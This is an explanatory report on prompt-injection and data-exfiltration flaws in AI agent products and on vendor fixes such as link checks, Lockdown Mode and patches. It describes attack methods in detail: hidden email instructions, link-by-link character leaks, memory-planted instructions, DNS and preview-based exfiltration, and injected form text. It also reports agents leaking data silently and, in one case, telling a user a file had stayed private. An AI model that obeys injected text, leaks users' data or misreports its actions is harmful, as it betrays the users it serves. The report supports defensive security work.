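# How AI vendors respond to security flaws in agent products, and whether the fixes restore users' trust

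## How AI agents are attacked, and what a fix can change

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, that let it act for a user. While a chatbot can answer a question about a contract, an agent can find the contract in the user's files, fill in the missing dates and send it to the other party. It works with the user's own accounts and reads much that the user did not write, including web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and strangers' code. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text therefore has some chance of steering it. Security researchers have reported flaws of this sort in products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other vendors, and some of the vendors' fixes have been much more thorough than others.

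*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data. Many agents on sale are designed to do the opposite, because an assistant is most useful in a mailbox, which holds sensitive data.

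### How an email can take over an assistant

Take an assistant that reads email, opens web pages and sends messages. An attack on it, adapted from an example that Anthropic published for its own browser agent, could run like this:

1. The attacker sends the user what looks like a supplier's enquiry. The email also contains a sentence in white text on a white background, telling any assistant to forward all messages with the word "confidential" to an outside address.
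2. The user, who has seen nothing odd, asks the assistant to read the day's mail and draft replies to meeting requests.
3. The assistant fetches the mail. Its software puts every message, white text included, into the model's context, the running text from which the model works out its next step. The user's request sits in the same text.
4. The model treats the hidden sentence as part of the job and issues a command to the sending tool.
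5. The mail service checks the login, finds it valid and sends the messages.
6. The assistant drafts the replies and reports only those.

The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, text placed in material the agent reads and written so that the model follows it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this "agent hijacking". The outcome in step 5 is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Email is one way to do this. An agent that opens web pages could also open an address on the attacker's site with the private text written into it, and the attacker would then find the text in the site's logs.

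OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a working prompt injection attack on the agent in its Atlas browser. A test email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI's own testing system found that attack, but criminals are trying the method too. Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) describes an invoice fraud that the email-security firm Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The messages asked financial controllers for about $88,000, as in ordinary invoice fraud, but also carried an invisible instruction for any agent that might read the mail first.

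The best public measure of how often such attacks work comes from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. One scenario required the attacker to get an email assistant to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent both did the harm and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). They could read the whole preceding conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But successes kept rising in step with attempts, so contestants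 were not running out of attacks that worked.

Newer models are still more vulnerable to attacks hidden in content that an agent processes than to attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of the typed attacks and 3.77% of the hidden ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is rough, but the difference is large.

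### A flaw in the model and a flaw in the code

An attacker can steal a user's email through either of two weaknesses, which need different fixes. One is in the model, which fails to tell instructions from data. The other is in the ordinary software around the model, which fails to check who is giving a command.

The model's weakness can be compared with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so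 far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

Throwing out every email that contains an order would not help either. "Forward the contract to the accountant" is a normal request if a colleague wrote it, but a theft if a stranger did. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that whether an action is a breach depends on who asked for it, for what purpose, and where the information may go. A perfect check would have to identify which piece of the context led the model to act. Developers cannot look that up and have to infer it from the workings of a neural network.

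The weakness in the code has a longer history, and security engineers call it the confused deputy problem. The "deputy" is a program that has powers its user lacks and can be tricked into using them for that user. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a protected system folder because it kept its statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing file, even though the user had no right to touch it.

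Agent products contain the same mistake. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the firm Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension agent. The extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's mail, but it never checked whether a person had clicked, so another extension could forge the click. In the email example, the equivalent would be a "summarise my inbox" button whose signal any program on the computer could imitate. The model makes no error there, because it carries out what looks like a proper request.

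A developer can completely fix a flaw that lets a forged signal trigger a command, because ordinary code can check where a signal came from and get the same answer every time. Once every path to the command includes this check, a forged signal fails no matter how the attacker words it. The point where a system must make this check is called a trust boundary. If the developer misses a path, the flaw remains, but someone can find and correct the oversight.

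Security writers often also call prompt injection a confused deputy problem, and the comparison has some merit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the payment service pays because the credential is valid. David C accepts the comparison but says that developers can't cure prompt injection as they can the classical confused deputy. Because a language model is "inherently confusable", they can only make an attack less likely and limit the damage.

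Attacks on AI agents have become less likely to succeed. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that an automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser without added safeguards, and in 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. Anthropic said that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. If each malicious email had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeded would be about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost.

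Success rates also depend on who is attacking. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an evaluation of ten defences, one purpose-built detector stopped every attack in a fixed set aimed at GPT-4o-mini. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, 28.0% succeeded. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thought that the laboratories' training was making attacks much harder, but he still advised against any deployment in which one success could do irreversible damage (Willison, 2026). OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

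### What a vendor can change

A vendor who receives a report about the email assistant has six things it can alter, alone or together.

The quickest fix is to block the route the attack used. If the stolen text left through a web address, the vendor can block that address. If the attacker's instructions arrived in white text, the vendor can strip white text from incoming mail. Either is a narrow patch, a fix that blocks the reported route but leaves the condition that made the attack possible. An attacker can switch to tiny grey letters in the next email. David C warns in particular against lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction. An allowlist, which permits only the destinations it names, is stronger, but one overly broad entry can still let stolen text out.

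A check on the caller would make the assistant accept commands only from the user's own window. This would stop the forged button press but not the attack that uses white text, because in step 4 the assistant itself issues the command to send.

A vendor can prevent more attacks by changing what the agent is allowed to do. The permission model is the set of rules for what an agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. David C cites a rule for it: when a model handles text from some party, its privileges should fall to that party's level. A stranger may not send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's mail should not be able to send any either, though it could still write drafts. A vendor can enforce such limits with a sandbox, an enclosure outside the model that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. The limits then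 hold even when the model fully follows the injected instructions. *AutoDojo* offers some support for this approach, since the defences that withstood adaptive attacks were especially those built into the system around the model. The root cause of a flaw is the condition whose removal would stop the reported attack and its close variants. For the email assistant, that condition is that one agent reads strangers' text, sees private mail and can send things out, and limiting its permissions comes closest to removing it.

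Many users want their assistant to send email, though, so the vendor can add an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mandatory human approval at decision points, and OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. A prompt that showed forty confidential messages about to go to an unknown address would probably stop the theft. A prompt that read only "Send message?" might not, and a user who had already answered many prompts that day might approve even the detailed one.

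Changes to the model's training are the least visible to users. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a model that drafts an injection, tests in a simulator how the agent would respond, and revises the draft. OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent against these attacks and released the new version to all users. Anthropic trains Claude on injections planted in simulated web pages, and adds classifiers, which are models that detect dangerous content or actions. A classifier may miss the white text, or flag the colleague's genuine request to forward the contract. Siu and colleagues regard this trade-off between safety and usefulness as unavoidable for any defence that ignores who is speaking and why.

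Last, the vendor can change the documentation. OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" and to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need. Such advice is sensible, but it leaves the product unchanged and relies on users to protect themselves. It can also be a vendor's only response, since vendors' policies differ on which reports count as flaws.

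### How a flaw reaches the vendor and the public

Most researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. The repair can take months. According to The Next Web, Microsoft received a report of Reprompt, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Contests are another way to find flaws. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the firm Gray Swan has repeated its injection contest several times in 2026, and the AI company Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other leading laboratories for injections against agent products already in use.

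A flaw that the vendor acknowledges may receive a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to find affected versions. A CVE usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and 9 or above is critical. The score depends on judgement and doesn't measure how good the fix is. EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed no action from the victim, scored 9.3. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the Varonis researchers who found SearchLeak, a later flaw in the same family of products, called it critical, while Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link. Both ratings are defensible, since the attack needed a click, but a single click could expose emails and security codes.

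How a fix reaches users depends on where the product runs. If the email assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor updates it once and every user gets the new version, often without noticing. This is fast, but it also lets the vendor fix a flaw without telling users, and those whose mail leaked before the fix have no reason to check. If the assistant is a program on the user's computer, the fix protects only those who install it. Some programs update themselves, but users who must update manually need a notice, and preferably a CVE, to learn that their version is unsafe.

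### Four questions for every case

A vendor's announcement that it has "fixed" a flaw can refer to any of these changes. Four questions make the responses comparable:

1. What changed? A blocked address and a withdrawn power to send mail are both fixes, and only the withdrawn power still protects the user when the model obeys the wrong person.
2. Did a close variant still work? If grey text succeeds where white text now fails, the vendor has closed a route and left the root cause alone. Where no one has published an attempt at a variant, the answer is unknown, which is weaker than no.
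3. What did the vendor tell users? They need to know that the flaw existed, which versions it affected, whether they must install anything, and whether their data may already have gone.
4. What did the fix cost in usefulness? An assistant that cannot send mail is safe from this attack and does less of the work its owner wanted done. If the cost is too high, users will look for the setting that turns the protection off.

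## ChatGPT: link restrictions, their bypass and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT can read a user's Gmail and open web pages in the same conversation, so instructions injected into an email can make it leak private text through a web address. OpenAI has known of leaks like this since early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting one that year and finding little interest at OpenAI in fixing it. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. In May 2023, Microsoft stopped it from loading outside images, whose addresses could carry the data. OpenAI added a check on links that December. Rehberger later found ways around the check and discovered that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps did not use it.

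### ShadowLeak and the first rule on links

On 18 June 2025 the security firm Radware reported a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The leak needed no image. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the user asks for research on the inbox, the agent reads the email, collects names and addresses from other messages, adds them to the end of a web address and opens it.

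In the earlier leaks, the user's browser or app loaded the attacker's image, so an employer had some chance of seeing the request. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers and opened the address from there, so nothing passed through the employer's network and the employer had no record to examine.

A plain instruction worked about half the time. Radware succeeded considerably more often when it made the request sound urgent and the address look like a staff-lookup page for a compliance check. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a similar email, written like routine office mail about a restructuring. Outside researchers had reported it in 2025, and it also worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such emails, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie.

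According to the timeline in Paganini's *ShadowLeak* (2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged the report on 3 September. Radware still commended OpenAI's collaboration when publishing the flaw on 18 September. Users did not have to install anything, but they could not find out whether anyone had already used the flaw against them, since any record of the requests would be on OpenAI's side.

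According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it received them, even if it was told to add something to the address. This stopped the reported version of ShadowLeak and probably had little effect on users, since few people need an assistant to construct web addresses. The agent could still read email from strangers, see private messages and visit any site that an email linked to.

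### How 37 fixed links can spell out a secret

On 26 September 2025, eight days after ShadowLeak became public, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around OpenAI's rule that the agent must not alter links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email containing a ready-made link for each letter, each digit and the space. The email instructs the agent to find a private detail and open the links that spell it. The agent follows the rule because it opens each link unaltered, and the attacker reads the characters in order from the server log.

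OpenAI's rule restricted what the agent could write in an address, but the agent could still choose which address to open, and that choice conveyed information to any outsider who could observe it. A choice among N equally likely links conveys log2(N) bits. With 37 links, each visit conveys about 5.2 bits, enough to identify one of 37 characters. Leaking a 16-character secret therefore takes 16 visits. Before the rule it took one, because the whole secret fitted into a single address.

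Cutting the number of links slows the leak but does not stop it. A random 16-character secret drawn from those 37 characters contains about 83 bits. With two links, each visit carries one bit, so the attacker needs 84 visits. With 1,369 links, one for every pair of characters, eight visits are enough. Even a single link leaks one bit if the agent can choose whether to open it. To stop the leak, a vendor has to keep private data from influencing the agent's choice or keep the attacker from seeing that choice.

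Rehberger pointed out in 2023 that the attack's requests may arrive out of order, and that a browser may reuse its stored copy of a page it has just loaded, so a doubled letter could go missing. Radware dealt with the ordering by making a separate link for each character in each position. For a block of 16 characters this takes 576 links for letters and digits alone, and the agent opens none of them twice.

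Splitting a secret may also make the theft less reliable. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an experiment on a locally run agent, splitting reduced the main measure of leakage by 73%, although it could evade defences that inspect each request separately. By contrast, the improved attack on ChatGPT that Radware sent to OpenAI on 29 September had a success rate of 100%.

### Instructions that stay in memory

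ChatGPT's long-term memory is on by default and keeps facts about the user between conversations. An attacker who can write an instruction to it does not need to time the attack, because the instruction persists into later conversations.

OpenAI already had two restrictions to guard against some of this. Once a chat had used a connector, a link to a service such as Gmail, it could no longer use memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT could plant two lasting instructions in memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker at every message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses were in the email, not in memory, so the restriction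 on stored addresses did not apply.

Radware's researchers also used the flaw to do harm without leaking data, by changing the medical history in a user's memory so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. In another variant, the agent sent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious email to each address.

OpenAI took longer to handle this report than the one on ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd, the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed the report to OpenAI. It contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware had asked about progress. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

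### Only addresses that are already public

Radware gives the date of the December fix but does not describe it. The most likely candidate is a rule that OpenAI explained on 28 January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, which does not mention ZombieAgent. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records addresses that it finds on the open web. Before an agent opens a link by itself, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, the page loads. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

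OpenAI considered relying on a list of trusted sites but decided that a list alone would not be enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites, so an attacker could route the data through one of them. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, which OpenAI says can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

The rule would block both of Radware's attacks as first reported. A public index is very unlikely to contain an address ending in the names of a user's colleagues, or 37 links newly made for one email. But the attacker can put 37 ordinary pages on a website and wait for the crawler to find them. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, and anyone with a large blog probably has enough indexed pages already. Each visit would still carry 5.2 bits. The attack now needs preparation and a site whose logs the attacker can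 read.

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could also stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, though he concedes that some data would still get out. Radware's links would comply with this restriction because they use a different address for each character position. Under the index rule, however, the attacker would need 576 indexed pages for a 16-character block instead of 36.

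Rehberger dates the stricter check to around August 2025, but ZombieAgent still worked with newly created links that September, perhaps because OpenAI had not yet applied the check to every part of ChatGPT. Rehberger names such gaps as the last remaining risk, since a developer who does not know about a safeguard will not use it. By March 2026, OpenAI said that the check, which it calls Safe Url, covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

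Checking web addresses does not protect against false entries in ChatGPT's memory. A user whose stored medical history is wrong could get bad advice even if no data leaves ChatGPT. Radware reports a single fix for the whole set of flaws and does not specify what OpenAI changed to memory.

The check also covers only web addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another way for data to leak, from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from this sandbox but still let it look up domain names, the step that turns a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup passes the requested name to outside servers, so the name can carry data out much as a web address can. The user only had to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a productivity trick, or open a customised version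 of ChatGPT that contained it. In a demonstration with medical results, ChatGPT told the user that the file had not gone anywhere while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and diagnosis. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished the fix on 20 February 2026.

A later test, reported in *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), is encouraging. Reworded injections failed to get secrets out of ChatGPT in all 48 valid trials, while the model accessed through the API leaked them in up to 100% of trials. Something in the product made a large difference, but the experiment could not show what. Because there were only 48 trials, the true leak rate in ChatGPT could still be as high as about 6%.

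### Training the Atlas agent

OpenAI also tried to make the model harder to fool. It announced the retrained Atlas agent on 22 December 2025, six days after the ZombieAgent fix. It made the update because its automated attacker had found a new class of attacks. OpenAI had trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success so that it improves over many attempts.

The training setup gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals because its attacker can read the target's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. OpenAI uses the attacks both as training material and to find where to improve the monitoring and other software around the model.

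OpenAI did not publish the agent's failure rates before and after the update, so users cannot tell how much safer it became. The company said that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Lockdown Mode, announced less than two months later, provides such a guarantee for some functions by disabling them.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with the outside world. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans. On 4 June it began offering the mode to personal accounts, free ones included, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gave these details in early December 2026:

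| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | None from the web, and possibly none in ordinary replies; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users cannot give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but users can upload them |
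| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access, and no changes to outside services, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

OpenAI enforces Lockdown Mode's central limits outside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the mode disables tools "deterministically", meaning that ordinary software switches them off whether or not the model has noticed an attack. When browsing, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injected email could still cause ChatGPT to pick out letters from 37 links, but the attacker's server would receive no visits. The attacker therefore couldn't see which links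 ChatGPT chose, whereas the earlier rules had only reduced how much those choices revealed.

Willison (2026) approved of Lockdown Mode's design because it restricts ways to send data out without relying on an AI model that an attacker could also fool. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and thinks the last of these is by far the easiest to remove without making a system much less useful. Willison added that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

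Lockdown Mode protects less well against data theft through apps. On personal accounts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, ChatGPT can still use data that an app has already synced, but cannot reach the service live or change anything in it. In a managed workspace, turning on Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app. If an administrator lets ChatGPT write to a ticket system that outside customers can read, an injected instruction could put confidential text into a ticket without any web browsing. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling write actions unless they are confident that an attacker could not see the result. This advice is sound but makes the protection depend on how well the administrator knows each app.

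Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from reaching the model. OpenAI warns that an instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page could still make an answer wrong. Because memory stays on, such an instruction might also plant a memory entry that affects a later chat where the user has switched the mode off. No one appears to have published a test of this, and OpenAI's other safeguards may prevent it.

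### The Elevated Risk labels

On the same day, OpenAI also announced an "Elevated Risk" label for people who keep the riskier functions on. The label now appears on a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. In Codex, for example, it is on the screen where developers can give the agent internet access, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, developers can limit access to an allowlist of sites.

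OpenAI uses the labels to warn users that a feature carries risks that "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's safeguards, but the labels do not restrict the feature. OpenAI says it will update the list of labelled features over time and remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It has set no date and no measurable threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate in an outside test, so users will have to take its word that a feature has become safer when the label is removed.

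### A way out that was not on the list

On 18 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in Lockdown Mode itself. ChatGPT can display HTML, the code that web pages are made of, as a small working page inside the conversation. *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (Capstone Technologies Group, 2026) reports that Check Point found a way to use these previews in the desktop app to send chat data to an attacker's server. The attack used a pop-up window that escaped the preview's sandbox, and the user did not have to click anything.

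The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) and other reports brought the news to the wider public in November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* said the attackers could have accessed a user's entire chat history.

*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) noted that Lockdown Mode did not restrict the previews. The mode restricts a list of functions that OpenAI considers dangerous, so anything OpenAI overlooks stays on. A stricter design would allow only functions that OpenAI had checked for ways to leak data. OpenAI's help page warns that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and the previews seem to have been one.

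The preview flaw, like the one involving domain-name lookups, was an error in ordinary code. In early December, OpenAI's list of restrictions still did not include previews, which suggests that OpenAI repaired the feature and left it running. On 26 October, OpenAI fixed a separate flaw involving the previews. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, had used that flaw to take over the account of anyone who opened a shared conversation.

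### Why the strict mode is optional

OpenAI does not expect ever to solve prompt injection fully, but it wrote in February 2026 that most users did not need Lockdown Mode, its strongest protection against the consequences. These positions are compatible if most users face little danger. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, whom skilled attackers are more likely to target. It says that most attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the model refuses. It also believes that people should be able to decide which risks to take. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said in June that the mode reduces functionality and usefulness somewhat, and that the tradeoff is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

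Users certainly give up a lot in Lockdown Mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. Someone who pays for Deep Research would get nothing from it while the mode was on. If OpenAI made the mode compulsory, many people would probably move their work to a product with weaker protections.

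But Radware's attacks needed an email address and a mailbox connected to ChatGPT, whether or not the victim was important. The version that harvested contacts could have spread to anyone who had written to the first victim. OpenAI has not published how often attacks succeed against ordinary users, the figure it most needs to support its argument.

OpenAI could also protect more people while disabling fewer features. A user can already turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but only after turning it on for the whole account. ChatGPT could instead switch to stored web pages by default whenever a chat has read private email. That would have prevented both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent from working as reported, and Deep Research would remain available for everything else. People could still do live research based on their own email, but only if they chose to accept the risk.

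It is unknown how many people have accepted OpenAI's offer, since neither the announcement, with its June update, nor the help page gives uptake figures. In January 2026, Radware put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. Those who have never opened the security settings rely on the index check and the model's training.

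## Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce: a patch and a confirmation step

ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode themselves, but people whose details are in a company's customer database have no say over the agents the company connects to it. In April 2026 the start-up Capsule Security disclosed a flaw in each of two platforms that companies can use to build such agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. In both cases a stranger could type instructions into a public form, and the agent that read the form would email customer records to the stranger. Microsoft patched its platform and published a CVE. Salesforce first pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions, then made approval the default for email.

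### EchoLeak and what came after it

Microsoft had already dealt with a similar flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the flaw, which the firm Aim Security discovered. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it would follow the instructions, look up other internal data and put that data into a web request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no known attacks on them. The US National Vulnerability Database independently scored the flaw's severity at 7.5, below Microsoft's 9.3.

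After the repair, Copilot could still take orders from a stranger's email. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more leaks that the network-security firm Cato Networks had found in the same product. All of them started with an email that the victim did not need to open. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, explains how the data got out:

- Microsoft restricted the sites from which the user's browser could load images, but one of its own services fetched images separately, and the restriction did not apply there.
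- Copilot saved a file containing a link, and something on Microsoft's side, probably an automatic link scanner, opened the link one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended.
- Code that Copilot ran in a supposedly sealed sandbox contacted an outside server directly.

Microsoft patched the leak through saved files on 11 November 2026 and the leak through images on 15 November. Tamilselvan gives no patch date for the sandbox leak. Cato knew of no affected customers. But 17 months after the EchoLeak repair, Microsoft was patching more ways for data to leak, and attackers still had a way in.

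### ShareLeak: did the patch hold?

Capsule found the Copilot Studio flaw, which it named ShareLeak, on 24 November 2025. It typed text into the comment field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists within a company. The text imitated a system message, which holds the agent builder's instructions. Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's real instructions without filtering it. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address through Outlook. The fullest account is a VentureBeat article, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026).

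Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. Software meant to stop confidential data from leaving the company did not react, because the agent had sent the email through a legitimate Outlook action.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule found it. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) also lists Microsoft's separate severity rating of "Critical".

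There is no good evidence that the reported attack worked after 15 January, although some later accounts claim that the patch failed. Claw Times, a news site, headed its report "The Patch That Didn't Hold". OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that data leaked "despite patches and safety mechanisms". VentureBeat's headline gives the same impression, but the words "exfiltrated anyway" refer to an email that left during Capsule's testing after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the request. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), for which Capsule shared its findings before publication, gives the same account. Neither article describes a test of the patched platform.

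There is also little evidence about how much the patch prevents. Microsoft's entry in MITRE's public CVE list, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), marks the fix as official but does not describe it. Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, in which a program treats special characters or markers in someone's input as part of a command. That fits this attack, which imitated a system message. The patch may remove such imitations, which ordinary code can do reliably. But a stranger could still ask for the customer list in a plain sentence, and the model might follow that request.

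An earlier attack on Copilot Studio shows why variants are worth testing. In July 2025 the research group Zenity Labs built a copy of a customer service agent that McKinsey had made on the platform and emailed it a prompt injection. The agent replied with customer data. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes many security researchers' reports as overhyped but calls this one sobering. Microsoft had patched the issue by mid-August, according to Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025). Three months later Capsule got the same result with a form instead of an email.

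Microsoft published the CVE a week after the patch. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for a vendor to assign one to a prompt injection in a platform of this kind. Microsoft wrote in the entry that Copilot Studio could have exposed sensitive information, but did not mention forms or outgoing email, so customers had little idea what to look for in their logs. They got those details on 15 April, 90 days after the patch. VentureBeat advises companies to check for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January. The flaw existed before Capsule found it, so companies with older logs have reason to check those too.

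### Three leaks through one form

Organisations use Salesforce to track sales and clients. Its standard Web-to-Lead feature puts enquiries from a public web form directly into their records as "leads", or possible customers, which an Agentforce agent can then process. Over about a year, researchers showed three ways to steal records through this form.

Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce Agentforce, in September 2025. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, instructions injected into a form's description field made the agent send data to a web domain on Salesforce's allowlist. The domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses.

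Capsule's attack, PipeLeak, used no web addresses. When an employee asked the agent to review a lead, the agent followed instructions in the lead, retrieved other leads' records and emailed them out. One form submission could extract records in bulk. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the tests never reached a limit, and the employee saw no sign that data had left.

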